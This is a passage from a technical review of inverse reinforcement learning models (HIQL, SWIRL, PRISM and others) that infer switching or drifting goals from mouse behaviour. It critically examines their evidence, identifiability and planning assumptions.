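In the mice with free access to water, the intentions were "exploring" and "tired". At each step, an exploring mouse was more likely to become tired than to keep exploring, so exploring lasted fewer than two steps on average. That is very short for a goal, and the "exploring" label may describe a few characteristic moves at the start of a visit.

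### One goal, three strategies

The Freiburg group also applied HIQL to data from nine thirsty mice choosing between two water spouts, a task known as a two-armed bandit. Only one spout gave water at a time. Once a mouse had chosen correctly on 75% of its last 15 trials, and at least 20 trials had passed, the water moved to the other spout. Each mouse did at least seven sessions of about 87 trials. The state was the mouse's last three choices and whether each had produced water, making 64 possible states.

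The BIC could not decide between two and three intentions, and the group chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically.

| Intention | What the mouse does | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 86% |
| Disengaged | Tends to stay after a win, chooses at random after a loss | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches after a win or a loss | 56% |

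The differences in accuracy arise partly because staying after a win and switching after a loss is the best strategy in this task, so trials that fit it are mostly correct. A more informative finding is that mice explored more often just after the water moved if they had been exploiting just before it moved. This suggests that exploring mice are attentive, unlike disengaged ones.

These mice presumably wanted water throughout, but they changed how they went about getting it or how much attention they paid. HIQL represents this as three rewards because only the reward can differ between its labels. A new label is therefore evidence that the behaviour changed, though the mice's goal may have stayed the same.

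### SWIRL: place and recent history

In HIQL, the probability of switching between rewards does not depend on location, so a mouse is as likely to lose its thirst in a distant corner as at the water port. Nor does the reward depend on where the mouse has just been. Ke and colleagues built SWIRL (switching IRL) to remove both limitations. Its switching probability $\tau(j,s,k)$ depends on the place $s$, as in the 2015 model of Nguyen and colleagues, and its reward can depend on the last $L$ places, counting the present one. With $L = 2$, the reward for arriving at the port can differ from the reward for staying there.

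The E step has two parts. For each mode, as Ke and colleagues call the labels, soft value iteration turns the current reward into a policy. The forward-backward algorithm then computes the label probabilities, using the switching probabilities for the places the mouse visited. The M step uses gradient methods to raise

$$\sum_{i,t} \sum_k q_{it}(k) \log \pi_k(a_{it} \mid s_{it}, s_{i,t-1}) + \sum_{i,t} \sum_{j,k} q_{i,t+1}(j,k) \log \tau(j, s_{it}, k)$$

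together with a term for the starting label. The first sum depends only on the rewards and the second only on the switching probabilities. Unlike IAVI, the reward update has no closed form, so the algorithm calculates how each reward affects the policy through 100 rounds of planning. A fit takes 15 to 30 minutes on a graphics processor.

Ke and colleagues fitted four versions, with or without place-dependent switches and with $L = 1$ or $L = 2$. The simplest corresponds to HIQL and another to the 2015 model. All four use the same solver, so this comparison changes one thing at a time, unlike the one between HIQL and dynamic IRL.

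They first simulated 200 trajectories of 500 steps on a grid where the water port gives a reward only on arrival or departure, and where the agent tends to switch goals after reaching one. Only the full model recovered the rewards accurately, and only the versions with place-dependent switches reliably found the right segments. The simulation included both features, so the result shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The algorithm still worked reasonably well after they shuffled 30% of the states and actions in the training data.

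#### The same mice, cut differently

For the labyrinth, Ke and colleagues used 119,000 steps from the thirsty mice's recordings, compared with about 4,000 in the clustered data. They divided these into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, so each trajectory could now contain many trips to the port and back.

Letting switches depend on location improved held-out likelihood, and adding history improved it further. The full model had a water mode, a home mode and an explore mode. HIQL had found only two intentions in thirsty mice, probably because the clustering had already removed most of their exploration. The way the researchers cut the recordings therefore affected how many goals the mice appeared to have.

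In the explore mode, the inferred reward was 0.7 for reaching the port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. Ke and colleagues connect this to the 90-second pause between drinks, but the history in the model is too short to represent the pause itself. A mouse that returns after 30 seconds and one that returns after five minutes arrive from the same neighbouring place, so the model gives both the same reward, although only the second can drink.

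Ke and colleagues also compared the segments that the four versions found. In the full model, water segments consistently ended near a visit to the port. The simpler versions switched modes rapidly, and some of their water segments included no port visit. This is useful evidence because no version was told where the port was. The check on the home mode is looser, since Ke and colleagues also accept home segments that end at either of the two nodes next to home.

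### Dopamine, and rewards that vary at random

A second dataset includes dopamine recordings, which provide a check independent of the behaviour. Mice wandered around an empty arena while researchers recorded fluctuations of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum. Software had already divided the behaviour into short "syllables" such as sniffing, grooming or running. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most common syllables and 159 trajectories of 300 syllables each. The state was the current syllable and the action was the next one.

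SWIRL with place-dependent switches, where "place" now means a syllable, did best with five modes. A longer history made its predictions worse, perhaps because merging repeated syllables had distorted the timing. All versions beat a hidden Markov model that uses no rewards, and Ke and colleagues infer that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour. But they also note that in this setting the two kinds of model are equivalent apart from how they learn the policy. A reward for every pair of syllables can reproduce any table of transition probabilities, so the advantage must come from the fitting procedure. Beating the single-reward baseline is a weak test, because that baseline scored −2.206 per step, slightly worse than the −2.197 from guessing among nine syllables at random.

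The correlations between the five reward maps and average dopamine were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. Ke and colleagues conclude that dopamine partly reflects reward in the two modes with the highest correlations. One of these favours moving into sniffing, and the other allows pauses along with other activity. Cao and colleagues proved that many different reward maps produce the same policy. These maps need not correlate equally well with dopamine, so the correlations depend partly on which map the algorithm returned.

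Random rewards could explain the same dopamine signal without any change of goal. Dopamine varied even when a mouse repeated the same transition between two syllables. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) treat the reward for each state and action as a random draw from a fixed distribution and try to infer the whole distribution.

Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's average total is at least as high as anyone else's. Wu and colleagues ask for more. For every threshold, the expert should be no more likely than the learner to end up below it, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Their algorithm repeats three updates:

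1. Estimate the distribution of the total future reward for each action.
2. Shift the policy towards actions that score well on a risk measure, usually the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.
3. Change the reward distributions to reduce the violations of dominance.

Choices can reveal this randomness if the agent dislikes risk. In a small simulated grid, one corner gave a reliable reward and another gave a random reward with a mean and variance of 1. A cautious agent chose the reliable corner in nine of ten runs. From these runs, the method identified both corners as rewarding and the random one as variable. Bayesian IRL, which models the researcher's uncertainty about a fixed reward, missed the variability.

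Wu and colleagues found a correlation of around 0.3 between average inferred reward and average dopamine on 159 sequences from the dopamine experiment, this time with ten syllables. SWIRL's five correlations average 0.27. The two studies prepared the data differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that five changing goals track dopamine better than one set of random rewards. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their method recovers a unique true reward.

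The two explanations make different predictions about the order of choices. If rewards are drawn at random from fixed distributions, the policy never changes, so similar choices should not cluster in time once the state is taken into account. For the agent that chose water nine times in ten and then home nine times in ten, this model would predict even odds throughout. Wu and colleagues note that in the dopamine recordings, the distribution for a single pair of syllables often has several peaks. Such peaks could come from a mouse that alternates between modes with different rewards.

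### PRISM: a network that remembers

A mouse may give up after a long series of disappointments, but in HIQL the next goal depends only on the current one. SWIRL's reward can depend on earlier places, but this requires a larger state. With 127 places, $L = 2$ gives 16,129 pairs, and each further step multiplies that number by 127. However, a mouse that moves one node at a time can produce only a few hundred of those pairs.

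The Freiburg group's *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, replaces both mechanisms with a recurrent neural network. Such a network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary of the past forward. At each step, it outputs a weight $f_t(k)$ for each of the $K$ rewards. The E step combines these weights with the policies:

$$q_t(k) = \frac{f_t(k)\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_t(j)\, \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

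In the M step, gradient descent trains the network to predict these probabilities. Optional penalties discourage abrupt changes in its weights from step to step. IAVI then refits each reward on the weighted actions, as in HIQL.

This E step is faster because it needs no backward pass, but it can't use later actions to correct earlier labels. When the mouse in the hidden Markov example picked water, then home, then water, the third choice made the trip home look like a slip. PRISM has to label the trip home without the third choice.

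#### A counter the chain cannot keep

The group tested the memory on another grid with barriers. The simulated expert kept a hidden frustration counter, which rose by one at every barrier and reset after each change of goal. The expert's chance of changing goals was 0.15 times the counter, up to 0.9. PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood, with HIQL close behind. The table gives the error of the inferred behaviour for each goal, measured by EVD.

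| Model | Rewards | Error, outward goal | Error, giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| IAVI | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 1 | 6.61 | 6.76 |

According to the paper's text, PRISM has the lowest error for both goals, but in its table, IAVI with a single reward has the lowest error on the outward goal. This is not surprising, because the expert starts every run with that goal. On the outward goal, replacing maximum causal entropy with IAVI lowered the error by 3.26, and then adding a second reward raised it slightly. On the goal of giving up, the same change of solver made almost no difference, while adding the second reward and memory lowered the error by 1.14. The gap between HIQL and PRISM suggests that memory accounts for about half of that reduction.

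#### Does the score include the answer?

On the 238 labyrinth trajectories, PRISM with three rewards found water, home and explore modes similar to SWIRL's. Its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, but the two scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't clearly show an improvement. Training PRISM took about five minutes.

SWIRL's score comes from the forward pass, so it gives each action a probability based only on what came before it. PRISM's network takes the present state and the present action as its input. The likelihood in the paper is conditional on those inputs, so if the held-out score follows the same definition, the network has already received the action that the model is supposed to predict. The score for a step would then be

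$$\log \sum_k f_t(k)\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t), \quad \text{where } f_t \text{ depends on } a_t$$

Suppose one reward always makes the mouse step left and another always makes it step right. A network that receives the action can put all its weight on the matching reward, which gives every step a probability of 1. The model's probabilities for left and right would then add up to 2, and it would get a perfect score without being able to predict anything.

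The group's robot test offers a way to check for this. They applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. A vision model encoded each camera frame, and a clustering algorithm reduced the frames to 2,048 states and the movements to 32 actions. The group switched off the penalties on abrupt changes for the robot data.

A network that receives the action could sort the 32 actions into $K$ groups and assign one reward to each group. Each policy would then only need to choose among the actions in its group. If the groups are equally common, this multiplies the probability of every action by $K$ and adds $\log K$ to the score. The table compares $\log K$ with the actual gains.

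| $K$ | Held-out score, mice | Held-out score, robot | Robot's gain over $K = 1$ | $\log K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The robot's gains follow $\log K$ closely. Real phases of behaviour could also raise the score, but there is no particular reason they would raise it by these amounts. The mouse scores rise more slowly, as expected when the network is penalized for changing its weights with every action.

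However, the paper also mentions a version in which the label depends on the previous label and the previous step's input, so the label would not depend on the present action. In preliminary experiments, this version reached a comparable log-likelihood with less interpretable rewards, but the paper gives no numbers. Scoring PRISM with its input shifted back by one action would settle the question.

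With $K = 4$, PRISM divided the robot recordings into approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. The boundaries were consistent across objects and scenes, which the group takes as a sign that goal-directed behaviour in general contains switches of intention. But grasping here means closing the gripper, which is itself an action, so a network that sorts steps by action would find this phase whether or not the operator's goal had changed.

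### How many goals?

All three models need a value for $K$, and none of the papers found one that the data clearly support. For HIQL, BIC was best at $K = 2$ in the labyrinth and tied between values in the bandit task. SWIRL's held-out likelihood in the labyrinth levelled off only beyond four modes, but the fourth mode split exploration into two similar maps, so Ke and colleagues reported three for simplicity. They also reported a history of two places, although three or four predicted better, because the longer histories hardly changed the segments.

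PRISM's scores were still rising at $K = 6$ on both datasets. The group chose three intentions for the mice because the labyrinth has two obvious events, reaching water and reaching home, and because SWIRL had used three. They chose four for the robot because five or more produced very short segments that nobody could name. They say that intentions beyond the true number of modes only break up the trajectories, even though the likelihood keeps improving.

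Even when computed properly, held-out likelihood is a fair guide to how many modes a model should have but only an indirect guide to how many goals the animal has. A mode label improves prediction if it captures anything that persists or recurs in behaviour, whether or not that thing is a goal. Rosenberg and colleagues found that exploring mice tend to alternate left and right turns. A model with one mode for left turns and another for right turns would predict their next move better than a single-mode model, although the mice might want the same thing at every turn.

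More flexible models can also fail to make use of multiple rewards. PRISM's group replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, a larger type of network. With three rewards in the labyrinth, it scored −0.87067 on held-out data, against −0.87071 with a single reward. It had in effect learned one policy, possibly because the three rewards stayed too similar for the network to tell them apart, as happens when EM starts from equal rewards.

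### Blending instead of switching

These models allowed only one goal at a time. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with SWIRL, went back to mixtures. It argues that real behaviour has no hard boundaries and that several tendencies can be active at once. A mouse grooming its side may be combining a grooming movement with a turn.

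Their method first learns a set of motifs from the way states follow one another. Each motif assigns a number to every combination of state and action, and together they satisfy

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \mu(s')\, p(s')$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the motif values, $\mu(s')$ lists matching values for the next state, and $p(s')$ is a distribution over states. If the reward is a weighted sum of the motifs, the Q-function is too, because the expected value of the next state is also a weighted sum of $\phi(s,a)$. A policy then comes down to one list of weights, $Q = \phi(s,a) \cdot u$, and a change in behaviour is a change in $u$. For continuous movement, the weights follow the same kind of random walk as in dynamic IRL. The difference is that dynamic IRL's maps represent goals, while motifs come from what movements are possible.

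The labyrinth test does not show whether goals switch or drift, because Wang and colleagues took SWIRL's division into water, home and explore segments as given. They fitted one set of weights to each and treated SWIRL's inferred rewards as the truth. Most motifs served mainly one of the three modes. Dynamic IRL, fitted without SWIRL's segments, produced maps that resembled SWIRL's even more closely than the motif model's did. The smooth model and the switching model therefore infer broadly similar goals for the mice, but they differ in how one goal gives way to another.

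The main test used freely moving mice, with the positions of eight body parts recorded 30 times a second. A small network predicted human labels such as walking, rearing and turning more accurately from the motif weights than from the output of three rival methods. The motif model was also best at telling real movements from mismatched ones, but that comparison has a weakness similar to PRISM's. Because the weights change with every frame, Wang and colleagues had to refit them on the test recordings before scoring, so the score measures how well the model describes movements it has seen. Each frame has 64 weights, while the movement in it consists of only 16 numbers, although the random walk limits how freely the weights can follow the data.

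Wang and colleagues test whether their smooth weights could be blurred switches. If an animal is in one state at a time and the model smooths the changes, blends should appear only around the moments when behaviour changes. If movements combine, blends should also appear in the middle of a long stretch of the same behaviour. They measure how evenly the weights are spread in both places, and present the test as evidence that their model does more than smooth a discrete one. The labyrinth models have had no such test, and it would be harder to run there because a mouse that wants both water and home still has to walk towards one of them, whereas it can turn and groom at the same time.

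## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a changing reward

The models of mouse behaviour differ in how many goals they include and whether those goals drift or switch. More recordings would settle some of these questions, but others would stay open even if a researcher knew the exact probability of every action in every place at every moment, because different rewards can produce the same probabilities.

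### One fixed reward in two settings

Even in the easiest case, where an agent has one fixed reward and a Boltzmann policy in a known environment, its behaviour determines the reward only up to one free number per state, because the value function $v$ can be anything. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from this result and examines what observing more experts adds.

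Cao and colleagues remove the freedom by observing the same reward in a second setting, with a different discount factor or different transitions. With tildes for the second setting, the two formulas for the reward must agree, which gives

$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde v(s') - v(s) + \tilde v(s)$$

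The researcher knows the left side from behaviour. Each action in each state gives one equation, and each state has two unknown values, so the corridor has nine equations for six unknowns. If the equations determine the values up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

In the corridor, a second discount factor is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, but nobody can set a mouse's discount factor. Changing the maze is easier, but the result depends on the change. A wall between the junction and the port fixes the value of the port relative to the junction but leaves the value of home undetermined. A tunnel from home to the port, without the wall, leaves the value of the junction undetermined. The wall and the tunnel together determine the reward up to a constant.

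*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains such failures through reward shaping, which adds $w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s')$ to a reward. Shaping never changes the Boltzmann policy in the environment with those transitions. The policies in two environments fail to identify the reward if some shaping in one environment changes the reward in exactly the same way as some shaping in the other. Cao and colleagues note that even when the equations have one solution, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward if the equations are close to redundant.

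The remedy assumes that the agent has the same reward in both settings, but a mouse may be thirstier on the day of the wall than on the day before. The equations usually outnumber the unknowns, so two different rewards will usually make them inconsistent. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, either no single reward fits both policies, or one does and it is unique up to a constant. A second setting can therefore test for a shared reward as well as identify it.

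Economists have a similar test that does not assume a Boltzmann policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to radars that adapt to what they detect. The observer varies prices and records what the agent buys with a fixed budget. Suppose that on Monday a portion of water costs a quarter of an animal's budget and a portion of food costs half, and that on Tuesday the prices are reversed. On Monday the animal buys two portions of food when it could have bought two portions of water for half its budget, so it preferred the food. On Tuesday it buys two portions of water when it could have bought two portions of food for half its budget, so it preferred the water. No single utility that rises with each good can explain both purchases.

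The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids such cycles of any length. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that a fixed, increasing utility can explain the purchases exactly when they contain no forbidden cycle. The number of steps needed to check $N$ purchases grows as $N^3$. The test can reject a fixed utility but cannot confirm one. For example, an animal that buys four portions of water on Monday and four of food on Tuesday passes because prices alone can explain the difference, but it would also pass if it had wanted only water on Monday and only food on Tuesday.

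Some methods can never reject the assumption of a single shared reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far it falls short of the best possible total reward. The method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that nobody had tried exceeds its limit multiplied by the number of pairs already tried. But a reward that is equal everywhere always stays in the set, as the zero reward did in Ng and Russell's condition, so the set is never empty. If one demonstrator always chooses water, another always chooses home, and both are declared perfect, equal rewards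 are the only ones left, which is the same misleading answer that the pooled fit gave for the 20 choices.

### A reward that may change at every step

A fixed end point can replace a second setting. An agent's last decision depends only on the immediate reward and a final payoff, while its earlier decisions also depend on what comes later, so comparing them separates the immediate reward from the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and others, give conditions under which the policy at each step determines a fixed reward up to a constant. The final payoff must be known, the agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and its possible routes must differ enough in how long they spend in each state. A mouse that starts at home in the corridor and makes three decisions meets these conditions.

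The argument collapses if the reward may change with time. For any policy and any function $v_t(s)$ of time and state, the reward

$$r_t(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + v_t(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s')$$

produces that policy. Three decisions in the corridor now involve 27 rewards and 18 independent probabilities, which leaves nine free numbers instead of three. In the labyrinth, 20 steps leave 2,540 free numbers instead of 127.

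The mouse whose visit was about to end stepped towards the water with probability 90%, then 79%, then 33%, while its reward stayed the same. With $v_t = 0$, the formula fits the same behaviour with a reward for stepping towards the water that falls from −0.10 to −0.24 to −1.10, as if the mouse were losing interest. Behaviour can rule out a fixed reward with a known deadline, because many policies are inconsistent with it, but no behaviour can rule out a reward that is free to change at every step, because such a reward can fit any policy.

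### Preferring few switches or few maps

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* narrows the choice of reward by looking for the simplest one that reproduces the policy. In one version, the simplest reward is the one that changes least often.

Finding the sparsest solution to a set of equations is usually hard, but here a greedy algorithm solves the problem exactly:

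1. Start at the last step and ask whether one constant reward can explain the policy from step $j$ to the end. This is a question about whether a set of linear equations has a solution.
2. Find the earliest such $j$ by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates.
3. Place a switch there, treat the value of each state at that step as the final payoff for what comes before, and repeat until the first step.

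Extending each stretch as far back as possible never adds an extra switch, because any part of an explainable stretch is also explainable. For $k$ switches in $T$ steps, the number of systems to solve grows as $k \log T$.

The theorem guarantees that no reward with fewer switches fits. Another reward with equally many switches, at later times, may also fit, and the true reward may have switched more often. For the mouse near its deadline, the algorithm would correctly find no switches. It would also find none for a mouse whose interest in water really had faded, if the fading produced the same behaviour as a deadline.

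The group estimates each action's probability from its frequency at each place and step in the recorded trajectories, computes an error bound, and accepts any reward that fits within the bounds. They tested this on simulated agents in a 5 × 5 grid, with 50 steps and five switches at random times. The table gives averages over ten random rewards. The agreement score is 1 if the algorithm divides the trajectory at exactly the true switch points, and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

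| Trajectories | Switches found (true number 5) | Agreement with the true division |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy known | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The method favours a single reward when data are scarce, so finding no switch is weak evidence that there wasn't one. The clustered labyrinth data contained about 200 trajectories. Even if all of them had passed through the same place at the same step, the bound for an action taken there a quarter of the time would allow its true probability to be more than five times higher or lower than the estimate, so almost any constant reward would satisfy it.

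Like dynamic IRL, the other version assumes that the reward at every step is a blend of a few maps, but it lets the weights change in any way. The matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step therefore has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so the group minimises the sum of the singular values, a standard substitute that ordinary optimisers can handle. On a simulated grid with a home map and a water map, this recovered both maps, while dynamic IRL gave a noisier version from far fewer trajectories. The split into maps is not unique here either, and the group rotated its maps to match the true ones before comparing them.

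A better test is whether the inferred rewards predict behaviour after the environment changes. The group gave each method the exact policy from an open grid, then added barriers in one new grid and sticky squares in another. The scores are log-probabilities of the true agent's behaviour in the new grid, so higher is better.

| Source of the predictions | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
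| Few-maps reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The few-maps reward came close to the true one. In the grid with barriers, dynamic IRL and the fixed reward both did worse than repeating the old policy. Dynamic IRL may have done poorly partly because it assumes that agents plan without knowing how their rewards will change, whereas the simulated agents knew in advance.

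### Agents that do not see the change coming

Ashwood and colleagues make the reward depend only on place, which removes most of the freedom described above. The ratio between stepping right and staying at the junction then reveals how much more valuable the port is than the junction, and the rewards follow from such differences in value. But converting values into rewards requires a rule for how the agent plans. The rule in dynamic IRL is

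$$Q^t(s,a) = r_t(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q^t(s',a')$$

With $Q^t$ on both sides of the equation, the mouse plans at every step as if its current reward would last forever, then plans again at the next step with a different reward. Dynamic IRL therefore has to solve a separate planning problem for every step, as *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* points out. An agent that knew its future rewards would have $Q^{t+1}$ on the right.

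The switching models also assume that the modelled animal never expects its reward to change, even though the models allow it to. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* and in PRISM, the Q-function for intention $k$ contains only reward $k$. The algorithm in the appendix of Ke and colleagues likewise computes each mode's Q-function from that mode's reward alone. Wang and colleagues also use the value function for the present moment when they convert their motif weights into rewards.

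Suppose a mouse at the junction will make two moves before its visit ends. At the first two moments it is sleepy, so being at home is worth 1 and the other places are worth nothing. At the third moment it will be thirsty, so being at the port is worth 4 and the other places are worth nothing. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, its first move depends on whether it sees the thirst coming:

| Mouse | Left, to home | Stay | Right, to the port |
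|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to stay sleepy | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Expects to be thirsty | 5% | 32% | 63% |

A model that plans the same two moves but assumes a permanent reward can reproduce the second mouse's probabilities only if its reward for home is 1.4 below the junction's and its reward for the port is 0.3 above the junction's. But at that moment the mouse likes home best and cares nothing for water. A switching model would probably label the first move as thirsty and so date the change of goal too early.

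Economists call an agent naive if it expects its present preferences to last. The distinction between naive and sophisticated agents grew out of Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on people whose preferences change with time. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later self will do but judges the result by its present preferences. For example, someone who wants to save money this morning but knows they will want to spend it tonight may leave their bank card at home.

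Unlike either of these, the mouse that goes to the port early treats its future thirst as its own concern, so its present and later selves don't conflict. The Michigan group's method assumes this kind of agent.

A sophisticated chooser is the easiest to recognise, because it will give something up to remove one of its options. For the other two kinds of agent, an extra option never lowers the value of a state, so they have no reason to give anything up to remove one. A model built on either would have to treat leaving the bank card behind as a mistake, or include a reward for not having it.

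A researcher could tell a naive agent from one that plans ahead by making some reward changes predictable and others unpredictable. A naive agent would behave the same before both kinds of change. The 90-second pause at the labyrinth's port may offer a natural version of this test. A mouse that has learned the interval and plans ahead would set off before the port refills to arrive on time.

Foresight could also be added to the switching models. With a probability $\tau(k,s,j)$ of moving from reward $k$ to reward $j$ in state $s$, and $V_j$ as the value function under reward $j$, the planning rule becomes

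$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_j \tau(k,s,j)\, V_j(s')$$

If the modelled animal anticipates changes of intention, every policy depends on every reward and on the switching probabilities. Each reward could then no longer be refitted separately, which HIQL and PRISM can do only because they assume that mice do not look beyond the current intention.

How much this matters depends on how long goals last compared with how far ahead the agent plans. Ke and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.95$, so a reward 20 steps away counts for 36% of its size. They also tried $\gamma = 0.7$ on recordings of mice in an empty arena and got very similar results, so the planning rule may matter little there. It probably matters more in a maze, where reaching a goal takes several moves.

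### A changing reward or a changing policy

An animal's behaviour can also change through learning while its reward stays the same. Ashwood and colleagues clustered the visits to find similar ones, which also removed each mouse's earliest visits. This suited them because they were not trying to model learning. Ke and colleagues assumed that the mice acted optimally, because the mice were running the best route to the water within the first of seven hours. But late in the night only about three quarters of the mice's runs to the water were perfect, so they may still have been learning.

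Methods for learning agents make the opposite assumption. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, hold the reward fixed and attribute all change in behaviour to learning. Their agent has a policy with parameters $\theta$ and uses REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, which nudges the parameters after every step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \gamma^t R(s_{t+1}) \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta_t)$$

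The update makes the chosen action more likely in proportion to the reward $R$ that followed it. If an observer knows the learning rate $\alpha$ and the parameters before and after the update, the reward is the only unknown.

Suppose an agent chooses between water and home, picks water with probability $e^\theta/(e^\theta+1)$, and starts with $\theta = 0$. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and a choice of water raises $\theta$ by 0.1, the reward must be 2, since the gradient of the log-probability is one half. After many such choices, $\theta$ reaches 2.2 and the agent picks water nine times in ten. Given the same choices, dynamic IRL would infer a reward for water that rose from 0 to 2.2, even though the agent's actual reward was 2 throughout.

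In practice nobody can read the policy's parameters, so Sivakumar and colleagues estimate them by grouping consecutive trajectories into bundles and fitting one policy to each. They then train a neural network to predict the reward that would explain the difference between one bundle's policy and the next. In simulated motion-planning tasks, this recovered the agent's reward. An earlier method needed the reward to be a weighted sum of chosen features, and its tests assumed that the observer knew the policy's parameters.

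A larger bundle gives more data but mixes policies from different stages of learning. For $B$ trajectories of $T$ steps, Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the estimated policy by

$$\frac{4\gamma(B-1)\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{BT} + 2\epsilon^2(B-1)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how much the policy changes between trajectories, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. If $\gamma = 0.9$, $T = 100$ and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta) = 10$, a bundle of ten has a better bound than a single trajectory only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0005. The sudden improvements that Rosenberg and colleagues saw in the labyrinth fit badly with such slow learning. The update rule is also a strong assumption for an animal. The same learning rule moves a policy differently depending on how the policy is parametrised, and nobody knows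 how a mouse's brain does this.

Both explanations can fit real data. In the empty arena, Ke and colleagues found that modes favouring pauses became more common towards the end of the recordings. The mice may have grown tired, which changes what they want, or they may have learned that the arena was empty, so that the same curiosity led to less exploring. Moving them to a new arena would help to distinguish the two, because tired mice would keep pausing, while mice that had only learned their surroundings would start exploring again.

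Other evidence could help in the same way:

- Learning depends on experience. If a mouse spends a day away from the maze without water and then runs straight to a port it used to ignore, nothing in the maze can have taught it to do so. Psychologists use a version of this test called outcome devaluation. They let an animal eat its fill of one food and then check whether it still works for that food, while withholding the food so that the animal cannot learn from the result.
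- A new goal changes choices everywhere at once if the animal plans. An agent that learns a separate rule for each place by trial and error changes only where it has been.
- Thirst comes and goes several times a day. Knowledge of a route usually lasts, so behaviour that returns to an earlier pattern and then leaves it again points to a changing reward.

None of these tests is decisive on its own. An animal with a good map can learn one fact and change its behaviour everywhere, just as it would if its goal had changed.

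### Following a reward while it moves

One model can include both fixed learning and a changing reward if the observer can watch the agents learn. In *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021) consider agents that start from random parameter values and climb towards higher expected reward. The observer sees each agent's successive parameter values, and the difference between consecutive values is a noisy estimate of the slope of the reward at that point.

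The algorithm keeps its own point $\alpha_k$ in the same space and moves it uphill using the observed slopes. It gives more weight to slopes measured near that point and adds random noise to each move. In the long run, it visits each point $\alpha$ with a frequency proportional to $\exp(\beta R(\alpha))$. The logarithm of a histogram of the visits therefore gives the reward, up to a constant and an unknown scale $\beta$. The observer needs neither the transition probabilities nor an agent that has finished learning.

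Unlike Ratliff and colleagues in their online method, Krishnamurthy and Yin keep the step size constant, so old evidence can lose its influence on the estimate. They analyse a reward that jumps between several functions according to a Markov chain, with jumps that are slower than the algorithm, about as fast, or faster. When the two speeds are similar, the estimate behaves like a random process whose rules switch whenever the reward does, rather than following a single smooth path as it would in the classical theory of such algorithms.

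If the reward changes much faster than a method can estimate it, the method can at best follow an average of the rewards, which is the same problem the pooled fit has. Dynamic IRL needs over a hundred trajectories, and each thirsty mouse made over a hundred visits in a night. Applied to one mouse, such a method might detect a preference that shifted from one night to the next, but it could not follow a change from wanting water on one visit to wanting something else on the next.

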